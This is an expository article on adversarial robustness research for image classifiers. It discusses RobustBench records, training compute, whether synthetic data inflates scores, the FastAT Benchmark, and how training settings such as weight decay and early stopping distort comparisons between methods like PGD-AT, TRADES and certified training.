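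The neural ODE model, which passes features through a simulated differential equation, had the largest drop. Part of it came from adversarial images made against the model's underlying network and then reused against the full model. RobustBench marks this model's AutoAttack result as potentially unreliable but does not mark either MeanSparse result, so the automatic warning misses some cases. The 75.28% that Bunzel gives for the most robust CIFAR-10 model is the AutoAttack figure for MeanSparse. A better attack has already lowered that figure, so it is out of date as a record.

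For most other models, the two columns agree to within a tenth of a point. But researchers have tried harder to break some models than others, so an unchanged score may only mean that nobody has designed an attack for that model.

### What the record cost

The WRN-94-16 has 366 million weights, and Bartoldson and colleagues trained it on 500 million images, counting repeats. They estimate the arithmetic operations (FLOPs) needed to train a network with N weights on D images as

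$$\mathrm{FLOPs} \approx 7822 \, N D$$

The usual constant for language models is 6. Adversarial training raises the constant by a factor of about nine, because each update first needs ten steps of PGD. Most of the remaining difference comes from convolution, which uses each weight at many positions in the image. For the record model, the formula gives 1.4 × 10²¹ operations.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that 10³⁰ operations would take 25,000 H100 or MI300 chips, which are high-end AI processors, about 3,000 years. At that rate, one chip could train the record model in 39 days. In practice, chips run well below full speed during training. At a third of full speed, a server with eight chips would need about two weeks.

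So a university group with a good server could probably retrain the record model once, but comparing two methods with three random seeds each would occupy the server for about three months, not counting tuning or the generation of 300 million images. Bartoldson and colleagues work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government research centre, and their whole project used more than 10²² operations over hundreds of runs. By contrast, Pan and Yao trained a much smaller network, ResNet-18, with PGD-AT in just under two hours per run.

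Researchers who build defences on the record-setting training recipe therefore tend to use it at a smaller scale. Huang and colleagues propose an addition to adversarial training that pulls the classifier's internal features towards those of an image-generating model. They tested it on CIFAR-10 with WRN-28-10, WRN-34-10 and a vision transformer, using up to 50 million synthetic images that an earlier team had released. They report consistent gains, but none of these runs used the strongest model.

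Researchers can stay near the top of the ranking with fewer resources. The third-place WRN-82-8 has 79 million weights and took the same compute to train as the fifth-place WRN-70-16, which has 267 million. Unlike a new training method, an addition that needs no retraining, such as MeanSparse, can use the record model directly.

### What a record leaves unexplained

The record model uses the TRADES loss function, from 2019. The original TRADES network, trained with a very slightly smaller ε, scores 53.08% on RobustBench, 20.6 points less than the WRN-94-16. Between the two, researchers enlarged the network, added hundreds of millions of images, averaged the weights during training, and changed the activation function and the learning-rate schedule. The two scores alone can't show how much each change contributed.

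New methods contributed little even to the last three points of progress. Bartoldson and colleagues followed the training recipe of the fifth-place WRN-70-16 and changed the size of the network, the amount and quality of the data, and settings such as the learning rate. A new loss function tested against their score would have to make up for all of these changes.

The ninth and tenth models in the table show what can go wrong. Both are WRN-28-10 networks trained with 20 million synthetic images. The tenth used the older recipe and reaches 67.31%, while the ninth used a new loss called decoupled Kullback-Leibler divergence and reaches 67.73%. The new loss looks slightly better than the older recipe, by 42 test images out of 10,000, but six points worse than the record. A somewhat deeper network, WRN-34-10, reaches only 57.09% with the new loss and no synthetic images. The difference between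 the two models trained with the new loss comes mainly from data, and it is about 25 times the difference that might come from the loss.

Real images from outside CIFAR-10 have a similar effect. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) lists the five best models of its time that used such images and the five best that did not. The weakest model with the extra images scored 59.64%, higher than the 57.14% of the strongest model without them. One team has a WRN-70-16 model in both lists, and its score was 8.7 points higher with the extra images.

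RobustBench has a column for extra data, but it covers only real images. It lists the WRN-94-16 as using no extra data and mentions the model's 300 million synthetic images in a note under the title, presumably because the image generators learned only from CIFAR-10's own training set. Anyone trying to find the cause of a gain needs the column to count synthetic images too. Pan and Yao object to leaderboards on these grounds, citing architecture and training settings as well as synthetic data.

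It would be unfair to blame the record paper itself. Bartoldson and colleagues held the method fixed and varied the other factors over more than 200 runs, then fitted a formula for the loss L:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B'}{D^{\beta}} + E'$$

The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the number of images grows. E′ is what remains when both are unlimited. B′ and E′ depend on the quality of the synthetic images, measured by FID, a statistical distance between generated and real pictures. A straight-line fit converts the loss into accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack:

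$$\text{accuracy} \approx 1.26 - 0.75\,L$$

Putting the record model's size and data into the formula gives a loss of about 0.70, of which 0.06 comes from the limited size of the network, 0.08 from the limited number of images and 0.56 from E′. That corresponds to 74% accuracy, close to the measured value. With an unlimited network and unlimited images of the same quality, accuracy would rise to about 84%. With perfect synthetic images, E′ falls to 0.48 and accuracy levels off at 90%, the predicted ceiling.

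The formula can also explain why the WRN-82-8 did so well. The earlier WRN-70-16 was too large for the number of images in its training run. Using the same compute to train a smaller network on more images gained 0.9 points. Finding this cause took controlled runs, because the record alone would not have revealed it.

The same combination of changes appears in work on larger images. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (2025) reports 71.54% accuracy under AutoAttack on ImageNet and credits larger models, more synthetic data and a new way to control an instability in training.

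### Whether synthetic images inflate the scores

Synthetic images create a problem of attribution because they make the models better. Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025) suspect in *Rethinking RobustBench* that they also make the test easier. With 300 million synthetic images and 10,000 test images, there are 30,000 synthetic images for every test image, and some are bound to be very close to a test image. A network could then, in effect, train on near-copies of the test images.

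Pan and colleagues compared images by their features instead of pixel by pixel. The synthetic sets were much more similar to the test set than CIFAR-10's own training images were. The test images that gained the most robustness also had the closest synthetic matches. Training on about 1% of the synthetic images, chosen for their similarity to the test set, gave robustness comparable to training on the full synthetic set.

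The 1% result does not by itself show that the published scores are too high. The experimenters used the test set to choose that 1%, whereas the teams in the ranking did not look at it and their generators were not trained on it. If a generator covers the whole range of CIFAR-like pictures, it will produce close matches for any new test image, and the network will be robust on those images too. In that case, the similarity is just how the extra data helps. The scores are inflated only if the generated images match these 10,000 test images more closely than they would match a fresh set.

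Image quality may explain part of the pattern. *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021) sorted six million synthetic images into ten equal groups by how easily a trained network could tell them from real ones, then trained a ResNet-18 on each group together with the CIFAR-10 training set. The most realistic group gave up to 4% more robust accuracy than the least realistic. The sorting measured closeness to real CIFAR-10 images in general, but images that resemble the test set are probably also more realistic on average. Pan and colleagues would therefore need to compare them with equally realistic images that have no close match in the test set.

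No one seems to have published a reply to Pan and colleagues, but some earlier evidence bears on the question. Li assessed 706 robust models in *OODRobustBench* (2024) and found that robustness on the standard test set rises almost linearly with robustness on shifted data, such as images from other sources. If higher scores came mostly from near-copies of the standard test images, they should not predict robustness on shifted data so well. But a strong overall trend can hide scores that are inflated by a few points in the handful of models with the most synthetic data.

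A better check would use CIFAR-10.1, a later test set collected to resemble the original. Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack on it and found that models with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 also tended to do better on CIFAR-10.1. Their models date from 2021 or earlier, before anyone had trained on 300 million synthetic images. Running the same test on the WRN-94-16 and on a similar network trained without synthetic data would show whether the gain shrinks on new pictures. Both test sets are public and the record model is already trained, so this would take far less compute than retraining it.

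## The case for retraining every method under common settings

Supporters of common-settings comparisons argue that the only way to show which of two methods is better is to train both with the same architecture, settings and data. This controlled experiment measures R(A, a′, s′), the missing term from the first section.

The question is pressing in fast adversarial training, which aims to match the robustness of PGD-AT with much less computation, usually by taking only one gradient step per image. Researchers have proposed dozens of such methods, and the gaps between them are small. Pan, Li and Yao (2024), in *Adversarial Initialization with Universal Adversarial Perturbation*, reported 49.18% robust accuracy for their best new method and 49.09% for an older one called NuAT, a difference of nine test images that any confounder could produce.

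### The FastAT Benchmark

Pan and Yao published the FastAT Benchmark in April 2026 to make these comparisons fair. It has three rules:

- Every method trains the same architecture.
- Every method uses the same schedule, optimiser and data augmentation.
- No method may use images from outside the standard training set, whether real or synthetic.

Pan and Yao rewrote all the methods in one codebase so that small differences between programs would not affect the results. For CIFAR-10, they report results for PGD-AT, PGD-AT with weight averaging, and 19 fast methods. Some fast methods change where the single attack step starts, using random noise or gradients saved from earlier in training. Others add a penalty to the loss, for example when the network's outputs on the clean and altered images differ. Free-AT uses each gradient twice, once to alter the image and once to update the weights.

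On CIFAR-10 every method trains a ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network, for 100 epochs in batches of 128 images. The learning rate starts at 0.1, with momentum of 0.9 and weight decay of 0.0005. Augmentation consists of random crops and mirror images. The recipe also includes label smoothing, which moves some of each label's weight from the correct class to the others, and weight averaging, which keeps a second copy of the weights and nudges it towards the current ones after every update:

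$$\bar\theta \leftarrow 0.9995\,\bar\theta + 0.0005\,\theta$$

The copy $\bar\theta$ is roughly an average over the last 2,000 updates, or about five epochs, and it is the network that gets tested.

Before training, Pan and Yao set aside 1,000 of the 50,000 training images. During training, they run ten steps of PGD on these images from time to time and keep the checkpoint with the highest accuracy. They repeat each experiment with three random seeds and report the mean and standard deviation.

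Applying the same checkpoint rule to every method can still help some far more than others. In the 2024 experiments of Pan, Li and Yao, the one-step method FGSM-RS scored 46.14% under AutoAttack at its best checkpoint and 0.00% at its last, while PGD-AT scored 48.68% and 48.93%. Testing only the final networks would have made FGSM-RS look worthless.

### Two versions of PGD-AT

These are the CIFAR-10 results for PGD-AT and six of the fast methods, with standard deviations over the three seeds:

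| Method | How it alters training images | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | Several gradient steps | 85.35% ± 0.14 | 44.33% ± 0.08 | 116 min |
| PGD-AT-WA | As PGD-AT, with weight averaging | 82.36% ± 0.32 | 50.49% ± 0.15 | 117 min |
| NuAT | One step, with a penalty on changed outputs | 80.98% ± 0.91 | 50.10% ± 0.18 | 49 min |
| LIET | One step, with label information removed | 80.68% ± 0.51 | 49.99% ± 0.15 | 43 min |
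| FGSM-PGI | One step, starting from saved gradients | 79.72% ± 0.63 | 49.89% ± 0.08 | 44 min |
| N-FGSM | One step, from a large random start | 78.59% ± 2.34 | 47.77% ± 0.41 | 32 min |
| FGSM-RS | One step, from a smaller random start | 77.66% ± 4.65 | 43.09% ± 5.33 | 32 min |
| FGSM-AT | One step, from the original image | 69.17% ± 0.95 | 37.28% ± 0.30 | 33 min |

On CIFAR-10, 15 of the 19 fast methods score higher than plain PGD-AT, although Free-AT does so by only 0.01 points. NuAT leads it by 5.8 points. None of the 19 beats PGD-AT-WA, the version with weight averaging. Pan and Yao's conclusion that well-designed single-step methods can match or surpass PGD-AT with much less computation is therefore too broad for CIFAR-10, where they surpass only the plain version. PGD-AT-WA also comes first on CIFAR-100, a similar data set with 100 classes. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, LIET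 leads PGD-AT-WA by 0.11 points, less than the spread between seeds.

NuAT takes 42% as long to train as PGD-AT-WA and scores 0.39 points lower. That gap is about three times its standard error, so it is probably not due to chance, but it amounts to only 39 test images. Such gaps also depend on the attack. LIET scores 1.8 points higher than PGD-AT-WA under 50 steps of PGD but 0.5 points lower under AutoAttack.

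The benchmark lists PGD-AT and PGD-AT with weight averaging (PGD-AT-WA) separately, with a 6.2-point gap between them, even though Pan and Yao write that they applied weight averaging to all methods. Plain PGD-AT used 1.30 GB of memory on CIFAR-10, while PGD-AT-WA used 1.39 GB and every other method used at least that much. The two versions also differ by 0.08 or 0.09 GB on the other two data sets. Plain PGD-AT was therefore probably the only method trained without weight averaging, which requires a second copy of the weights. If so, the fast methods should be compared with PGD-AT-WA, and most of their apparent lead over PGD-AT comes from weight averaging.

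Pan and Yao argue that techniques applied to every method "do not introduce any comparative advantage". For weight averaging, w, to leave the gap between methods A and B unchanged, it would have to help both equally:

$$R(B, s+w) - R(B, s) = R(A, s+w) - R(A, s)$$

The right-hand side is 6.2 points if A is PGD-AT. The left-hand side is unknown because the benchmark has no results for the fast methods without averaging. Researchers have also disagreed about whether averaging is a setting or part of a method. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) studied more than ten fast methods and then proposed a new one with its own form of weight averaging. A benchmark that applies averaging to every method removes part of what such a method contributes.

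The common recipe may also suit methods developed by the people who chose it. Four of the 19 fast methods come from earlier papers by Pan, Yao and their collaborators, and all four rank among the top six fast methods. At least three of them were developed with weight averaging at the same rate of 0.9995. The ranking may still be right, but it would be more convincing if people with no method in the table had chosen the recipe.

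### Why one run is not enough

*Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) presented FGSM-RS as equal to PGD-based training while requiring much less computation. In the benchmark, FGSM-RS averages 1.2 points below plain PGD-AT, with a standard deviation of 5.33. Two runs at about 46% and one at about 37% would produce those figures. With such runs, a researcher who trained the model only once could report FGSM-RS as either nearly two points ahead of plain PGD-AT or seven points behind it.

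The sudden collapse behind this spread is called catastrophic overfitting, because the network becomes robust to the training attack and to almost nothing else. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, found that such a network can adapt to one size of change. They trained a network against single steps of 8/255. It classified 91% of images correctly after single steps of 5/255, but only 38% after smaller steps of 3/255. Under PGD it got almost none right at either size. The collapse often happens within a single epoch, and the random seed can determine whether it happens.

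Teymourian and colleagues also ran their own common-settings comparison, with three seeds per method. FGSM-RS on ResNet-18 averaged 14.15% accuracy under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 20.01, which is what one run at 42.45% and two at zero would give. On PreActResNet-18, which has the same layers in a slightly different order, FGSM-RS averaged 42.48% with a standard deviation of 0.23. NuAT, the best fast method in the benchmark, averaged 18.60% on ResNet-18 with a standard deviation of 19.21.

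Three seeds are enough to show this instability but too few to measure it well. The standard error of the benchmark's FGSM-RS average is about 3.1 points, and reducing it to half a point would take about 114 runs, or 60 GPU-hours. Even a precise average would be a poor summary of a method that either works or collapses, because it may be far from every run's score. Reporting how many runs collapsed and the average of the rest would be more useful.

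Three seeds are enough for the stable methods. In the benchmark, the standard error is 0.1 points for NuAT and half that for FGSM-PGI. But these figures include only the variation from training. All the runs use the same 10,000 test images, and a different set could shift every score by about half a point.

### What the comparison costs

Based on the training times Pan and Yao report, training the whole benchmark with three seeds took about 344 GPU-hours, or two weeks on one GPU, plus the time to run the attacks. Training all 21 CIFAR-10 rows once takes 62,476 seconds, or 17.4 GPU-hours, so three seeds take 52 hours. CIFAR-100 takes the same amount of time. Tiny-ImageNet, with 20 rows, takes about 80 hours per seed.

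By the previous section's estimate, one training run of the record WRN-94-16 would take about 2,800 GPU-hours, 54 times the cost of the benchmark's CIFAR-10 results with all three seeds included. (Pan and Yao don't name their GPU, so the ratio is rough.)

These GPU times do not include tuning. Suppose each of the 21 methods got ten trials on CIFAR-10 with different settings, then three final runs with the best settings. The trials would take 174 GPU-hours and the final runs 52, for a total of 226, or nine and a half days on one GPU. That is more than four times the GPU time of the untuned comparison, but less than a tenth of the GPU time needed to train one record model.

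Because the benchmark keeps compute low, every network in it is at least 23 points less robust than the record model. This affects which method comes out better only if the differences between methods change on larger networks or with more data.

### Identical settings and equal tuning

The main objection to the benchmark is that a learning rate or number of epochs that suits one method may suit another badly, in which case the comparison measures how well each method fits the shared settings. This appears to have lowered the score of plain PGD-AT, which was 44.33% in the benchmark but 48.51% on the same architecture in a 2020 study with another schedule. The 48.68% that Pan, Li and Yao reported came from a 110-epoch schedule with sharp cuts in the learning rate at epochs 100 and 105. If PGD-AT had scored 48.68% in the benchmark, NuAT's lead would have been 1.4 points instead of 5.8.

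Changing the training settings can even reverse which method ranks higher. In the benchmark, N-FGSM beats plain PGD-AT on ResNet-18 by 3.4 points. Teymourian and colleagues compared the same two methods on the same architecture, data set and attack, and found N-FGSM 2.5 points worse. Both groups applied common settings and averaged three seeds, but they chose different settings, including the training schedule. So a controlled experiment shows which method is better under its own settings, but that method may not be better in general.

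Some settings cannot be the same for every method. Free-AT trains on each batch several times in a row, so Teymourian and colleagues gave it 10 epochs with eight repeats and a lower learning rate. NuAT has a penalty weight, λ, that FGSM-RS lacks. NuAT's inventors generally used λ = 4, but Teymourian and colleagues found that training collapsed with this value on data sets with many classes, so they lowered it to 1 for those. With that change, NuAT had the highest AutoAttack score of any single-step method in their CIFAR-100 results for ResNet-18, at 22.19%. In the FastAT Benchmark, it came last on CIFAR-100, at 14.41%. The cause isn't certain, because the two comparisons differ in other ways and Pan and Yao do not give their value of λ in the paper. But a reader who saw only one of these results could easily draw the wrong conclusion about NuAT.

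There are three ways to choose settings, and each answers a different question.

With **identical settings**, researchers train every method using the same recipe. A researcher can use the results to predict the effect of changing only the training method in an existing project. This design takes the least compute and is the easiest to check, but it is also the most easily biased, since whoever picks the recipe may pick one that suits a favourite method.

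**Equal tuning budgets** let the settings differ but give every method the same chance to find good ones:

$$\max_{s \in T_B} R(B, s) - \max_{s \in T_A} R(A, s)$$

T_A and T_B are the sets of settings tried for methods A and B, and each maximum is chosen on held-out images. Comparing the methods at their best settings is usually the fairest way to tell whether B is better than A. CTBENCH, a benchmark of training methods for certified accuracy, tunes each method in a similar way. But equal tuning can mean equal numbers of trials or equal computing time. In the FastAT Benchmark, each trial of PGD-AT-WA takes nearly four times as much computing time as a trial of the quickest method, so with equal computing time the quickest method gets nearly four times as many trials.

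Using the best settings from each method's original paper prevents the complaint that a rival ran the method badly, but those settings may reflect very different amounts of tuning. A method whose inventors tried 100 combinations may be compared with one whose inventors tried five. The inventors may also have tuned for another architecture, in which case their settings are no longer the best.

Researchers often mix these designs. Teymourian and colleagues used the original authors' settings on familiar data sets and made what they call reasoned adjustments on new ones. They say they spent at least as much time tuning many of the rival methods as tuning their own. That is better than what most researchers do, but time spent is hard to verify. A list of the settings tried for each method would let readers judge the effort.

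### Whether a fast method should need tuning

Teymourian and colleagues object to retuning fast methods for each new data set. If a method needs several training runs to find settings that work, they argue, "one can no longer consider it fast", and its users might as well run PGD-AT. On this view, a fair comparison means fixing each method's settings once, testing it on many data sets and architectures, and counting any failures under those settings against it.

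In the benchmark's timings, PGD-AT-WA takes 2.4 times as long as NuAT, so only two full runs of NuAT fit in the time of one PGD-AT-WA run. The fastest method, FGSM-RS-CS, can be run three times in that time. Even with that method, a search over five values of one setting would take longer than one PGD-AT-WA run.

Teymourian and colleagues support the argument with experiments on PathMNIST, a collection of small images of human tissue. They tried five values of the main setting of GradAlign, a method that penalises the network when nearby gradients point in different directions. Its accuracy under ten steps of PGD never exceeded 9%. N-FGSM is a clearer example of the problem because one of its settings did work. With its usual step size, it scored 48.73% on CIFAR-10 and 18.84% on PathMNIST. Halving the step size raised the PathMNIST score to 37.08% but lowered the CIFAR-10 score to 39.84%,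 so anyone using N-FGSM on both datasets would need to search for a suitable step size for each.

Their own method, SORA, adjusts the step size during training. It compares the gradient before the attack's step with the gradient after it. If the two agree, the loss is rising in a nearly straight line and a long step is safe. If they differ, the step may have gone past the point of greatest loss, and the next one should be shorter. The rule is

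$$\alpha^* = \min\left(\alpha_{\max}, \frac{\alpha_0}{1 - v}\right)$$

where v is a running measure of the agreement, α₀ is a constant, and α_max is the longest step allowed. (When v reaches 1, the method uses α_max.) Training already computes both gradients, so the adjustment costs almost nothing. With the same constants throughout, SORA scored 43.83% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with PreActResNet-18, and 35.54% on PathMNIST. N-FGSM scored 43.95% and 1.90%.

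The argument is persuasive for someone who needs one robust model for a new data set and has little computing time. It is weaker for a team that will retrain the same model many times, because the team does the search once and saves time on every later run. The argument also depends on the slower alternative working without a search. PGD-AT did work on PathMNIST, with 48.41% on ResNet-18. But TRADES, another multi-step method, put every image in the same class on ResNet-18 and SENet-18 when it used the penalty weight recommended for CIFAR-10. The two versions of PGD-AT in the FastAT Benchmark suggest that settings matter for multi-step training too.

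SORA's own constants also had to be tuned. Teymourian and colleagues tried 27 combinations on each of three data sets. They used one of these, PathMNIST, to calibrate α₀ and the speed at which v changes, because CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were too easy to show a difference. Raising α₀ from 0.02 to 0.05, with the other constants at their chosen values, lowered PathMNIST accuracy under PGD from 45.56% to 19.90%. They therefore chose SORA's constants partly on the data set where its advantage over N-FGSM is largest, while N-FGSM's score of 1.90% came from settings its inventors recommended.

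TissueMNIST, another medical data set, is a fairer test of fixed settings because Teymourian and colleagues tuned no method on it. N-FGSM scored 48.15% under AutoAttack on PreActResNet-18, and SORA 47.06%. N-FGSM was also slightly ahead on ResNet-18 and SENet-18. SORA had higher clean accuracy on all three architectures, by 0.7 to 1.4 points.

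## How much of a claimed gain comes from training settings

Settings can change the ranking of the slower training methods as well as the fast ones. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues reported that TRADES beat PGD-AT by 9.6 points. A year later, Rice and colleagues closed the gap by using a copy of the PGD-AT network saved earlier in training, with the same loss function and training attack.

### Robust overfitting

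Adversarially trained networks can become less robust on test images while still improving on the training images, an effect Rice and colleagues named robust overfitting. For most image classifiers, accuracy on new images instead levels off or keeps rising with longer training, even after they have memorised the training set. In the CIFAR-10 run mentioned in the first section, Rice and colleagues trained for 200 epochs and divided the learning rate by ten at epochs 100 and 150. Robust error on the test images dropped to 43.2% soon after the first cut, then rose to 51.4% while robust error on the training images kept falling.

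Clean accuracy does not reveal robust overfitting. The network's clean error fell from 13.9% at its most robust point to 13.4% at the end of training, while the network lost eight points of robustness. Robust overfitting appears only on new images and without a change of attack, whereas the catastrophic overfitting of one-step methods appears even on training images when the attack is stronger.

Robust error also rose on other data sets as training continued, from 71.9% to 78.6% on CIFAR-100 and from 62.7% to 85.5% on ImageNet, where Rice and colleagues continued training published networks. Wider networks had lower robust error but still lost robustness late in training. Penalizing large weights, blanking out part of each training image, and blending images in pairs each helped a little, but none left the final network as robust as stopping early did. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class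 Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) lists newer remedies and reports that the overfitting is much milder when the allowed change is 2/255 instead of 8/255.

### How PGD-AT caught up with TRADES

Rice and colleagues took the most robust checkpoint from a PGD-AT run and tested it with the 20-step attack from the TRADES paper. The checkpoint's robust error was 42.3%, compared with the 43.4% that Zhang and colleagues had reported for TRADES. With a slightly stronger version of the attack, robust error was 43.2% for PGD-AT and 45.0% for TRADES.

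TRADES already benefited from early stopping. Its public code cuts the learning rate at epoch 75 and stops one epoch later, although the paper describes a run of 100 epochs. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES for longer, its robust error rose from 45.0% to 50.6%. The original comparison was therefore between a TRADES network stopped before its robust error rose and a PGD-AT network trained for 200 epochs.

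One weakness of the new comparison is that Rice and colleagues chose their checkpoint by looking at the test set. Picking the best of many checkpoints this way makes the result look slightly better than it should, because the best checkpoint is partly just lucky on those images. To measure the effect, they held out 1,000 training images and used them to decide when to stop. The chosen network had a robust error of 46.9% on the test set, and the best checkpoint in the run had 46.7%. Looking at the test set therefore lowered the error by 0.2 points, much less than PGD-AT's lead of 1.1 or 1.8. They ran this check on a small residual network instead of the wide one in the comparison, but the effect would have to be several times larger there to erase PGD-AT's lead.

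The two methods were also less closely matched than they appeared. Rice and colleagues say they used the same architecture as Zhang and colleagues, but they report a depth of 28 layers rather than 34. The shallower network probably put PGD-AT at a disadvantage, if it had any effect. Rice and colleagues also trained PGD-AT with a weight decay of 0.0005, compared with 0.0002 in the TRADES code, and this difference worked in PGD-AT's favour.

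### Twenty-one papers and their settings

Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, noticed the difference in weight decay while trying to explain why PGD-AT had caught up with TRADES. Early stopping could not be the reason if TRADES already used it. The PGD-AT network of Rice and colleagues was also more robust than the 2017 original even at the end of training, without early stopping.

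"Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training" tabulated the settings from the papers and code for 21 versions of adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The number of epochs ranged from 30 to 300, the batch size from 32 to 256 and the highest learning rate from 0.01 to 0.3. Four papers used a weight decay of 0.0001, nine used 0.0002 and eight used 0.0005. Only TRADES and the study by Rice and colleagues stopped training early. Researchers had carefully matched architectures but had paid much less attention to these training settings.

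Pang and colleagues then retrained PGD-AT many times, usually changing one setting at a time. They trained for 110 epochs and kept the checkpoint that did best against ten steps of PGD. These are some of their results for WRN-34-10:

| Change from the default | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| None (weight decay 0.0005) | 86.07% | 52.19% |
| Weight decay 0.0002 | 86.14% | 48.72% |
| Weight decay 0.0001 | 85.87% | 46.43% |
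| Adam optimiser instead of SGD | 81.00% | 46.52% |
| Nesterov version of SGD | 86.80% | 51.93% |
| Evaluation-mode batch normalisation | 87.38% | 51.93% |
| Label smoothing of 0.2 | 86.09% | 53.00% |
| Learning rate raised gradually over 10 epochs | 86.35% | 51.96% |
| Training attack cut short in early epochs | 88.29% | 50.19% |

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each update, which helps keep the network from fitting its training images too closely. Lowering it from 0.0005 to 0.0001 reduced accuracy by 5.8 points under AutoAttack and 7.2 under PGD, but changed clean accuracy by only 0.2. By comparison, doubling the network's width at the higher weight decay added 1.1 points. A double-width network with a weight decay of 0.0002 scored 49.03%, three points less than the narrower network with 0.0005. Someone comparing those two networks could wrongly conclude that extra width harms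 robustness.

Networks with low weight decay learn faster and start to overfit sooner, so they might just have needed an earlier cut in the learning rate. Pang and colleagues tested this by moving the first cut from epoch 100 to epoch 40, before the overfitting began. The networks reached the same clean accuracy as before but were still less robust than those with higher weight decay.

The choice of batch normalisation mode mattered less. Batch normalisation rescales the features inside a network, using the mean and spread of the current batch of images in training mode and a running average from earlier batches in evaluation mode. Either mode can be used when creating adversarial examples, and the TRADES code and the code of Rice and colleagues differ on this too. On six architectures, evaluation mode raised clean accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points and changed AutoAttack accuracy by between −0.3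 and +0.2 points. Label smoothing gained up to 0.8 points on the wide network. Gradually raising the learning rate at the start made almost no difference, nor did gradually raising the size of the training attack.

Changing one training setting at a time can make that setting look harmful when the trouble is that another no longer suits it. When Pang and colleagues raised the batch size from 128 to 512 images, accuracy under PGD fell by 6.4 points with the learning rate left at 0.1, but by only 1.1 when they raised the rate in proportion. The same problem may affect their comparison of optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into weight updates. Four variants of SGD, the usual optimiser, scored within 0.6 points of one another, while Adam scored 5.7 points below the default, but they tested Adam at a single learning rate, with a schedule that suits SGD.

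Cutting the training attack short can look like an improvement under a weak test. It raised clean accuracy by 2.2 points and lowered robust accuracy by only 0.5 points under ten-step PGD, but the drop was 2.0 points under AutoAttack, a stronger test.

### Two methods and two values of weight decay

Pang and colleagues also retrained TRADES, which makes it possible to measure how much weight decay distorts a comparison with PGD-AT. The following AutoAttack results are all for WRN-34-10 at ε = 8/255, with the same activation function and with batch normalisation in training mode:

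| | Weight decay 0.0002 | Weight decay 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 48.72% | 52.19% |
| TRADES | 50.94% | 53.83% |
| Lead of TRADES | 2.22 | 1.64 |

TRADES is better at either value. Now suppose that one paper reports PGD-AT at 0.0002 and a later one reports TRADES at 0.0005. A reader who subtracts the first figure from the second gets a lead of 5.11 points, which splits into two parts in the same way as the formula in the first section:

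$$53.83 - 48.72 = \underbrace{(53.83 - 52.19)}_{\text{method: } 1.64} + \underbrace{(52.19 - 48.72)}_{\text{weight decay: } 3.47}$$

Two-thirds of the apparent gain comes from weight decay. With the values swapped, the same arithmetic gives

$$50.94 - 52.19 = \underbrace{(50.94 - 48.72)}_{\text{method: } 2.22} + \underbrace{(48.72 - 52.19)}_{\text{weight decay: } -3.47}$$

and TRADES appears to be 1.25 points worse than the method it improves on. Depending on a number that few readers would check, the same two methods can produce anything from a loss of 1.25 points to a gain of 5.11.

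The second case closely resembles the comparison by Rice and colleagues, who found PGD-AT ahead by 1.1 points, or 1.8 with the stronger attack. They were right that early stopping had accounted for most of TRADES's original lead. But PGD-AT's slight lead in their comparison probably came from the higher weight decay.

Most of the figures in these comparisons come from single runs, but random variation is unlikely to explain a lead of 1.64 points. Pang and colleagues trained TRADES five times in a nearly identical setup and found a standard deviation of 0.10. The size of the lead depends on the attack. Under ten steps of PGD, TRADES leads by 2.5 points at the lower weight decay and 0.8 at the higher.

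Weight decay also helps some methods more than others. Raising it from 0.0002 to 0.0005 added 3.5 points for PGD-AT and 2.9 for TRADES, but only 1.4 for Free-AT and 1.1 for FGSM-RS, which had much shorter training schedules.

The higher value also put TRADES back at the top of the AutoAttack ranking for models trained without extra data. The retrained WRN-34-10 averaged 53.94%, against 53.74% for the previous best model, which used a newer method and a network twice as wide. Pang and colleagues concluded that testing old methods with their released code or weights would underrate some effective ones.

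Later work adopted their recommendations. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) followed them in *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training* to make comparisons fair, and the FastAT Benchmark uses the same weight decay of 0.0005. Training schedules still vary. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) uses the 110-epoch schedule for some experiments and 200 epochs for others, to match the best rival methods.

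### Certified training and interval bounds

Comparisons of certified accuracy across papers depend on the settings used in training, even though a proof of robustness does not depend on how hard an attacker tried. Certified training produces networks whose robustness is easier to prove. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) retuned six certified training methods.

All six build on interval bound propagation, or IBP. Instead of passing one image through the network, IBP passes a range for every colour value and works out the range that each layer can produce. Mao and colleagues give the example of a tiny network

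$$y = 2 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$$

where both inputs lie between −1 and 1, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The sum lies between −2 and 2, so the ReLU gives something between 0 and 2, and so does y. This proves that y is never negative for any allowed input. In a classifier, the same procedure can prove that the correct class always scores highest. During training, IBP uses the final ranges to compute the worst loss that could possibly occur, and the network learns to reduce it.

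The ranges are usually too wide, because IBP treats the features in each layer as if they varied independently. A network trained this way gives up a lot of clean accuracy to keep them narrow. Three of the other methods try to reduce this cost:

- CROWN-IBP computes tighter bounds for the network's final output.
- SABR uses PGD to find an adversarial example, then applies IBP only to a small box around it.
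- MTL-IBP trains on a weighted average of the ordinary PGD loss and the IBP loss.

After training, a separate program called a verifier tries to prove that each test image is safe. Mao and colleagues allowed it up to 1,000 seconds per image. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, training the MTL-IBP network took 10 hours on one GPU and certifying it took 75. Certifying one network for each of the six methods took 322 hours, or more than 13 days. This computing time is the main reason researchers in this field copy results from earlier papers instead of measuring them again.

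### What goes wrong with quoted numbers

When a paper quotes an earlier method's published result, that method stays at its old settings, while the new method gets as much tuning as its inventors can manage. The inventors can also stop tuning once they beat the quoted result, so their own result, which becomes the next one to beat, may also be lower than their method could achieve. Mao and colleagues say that this under-tuning is systematic.

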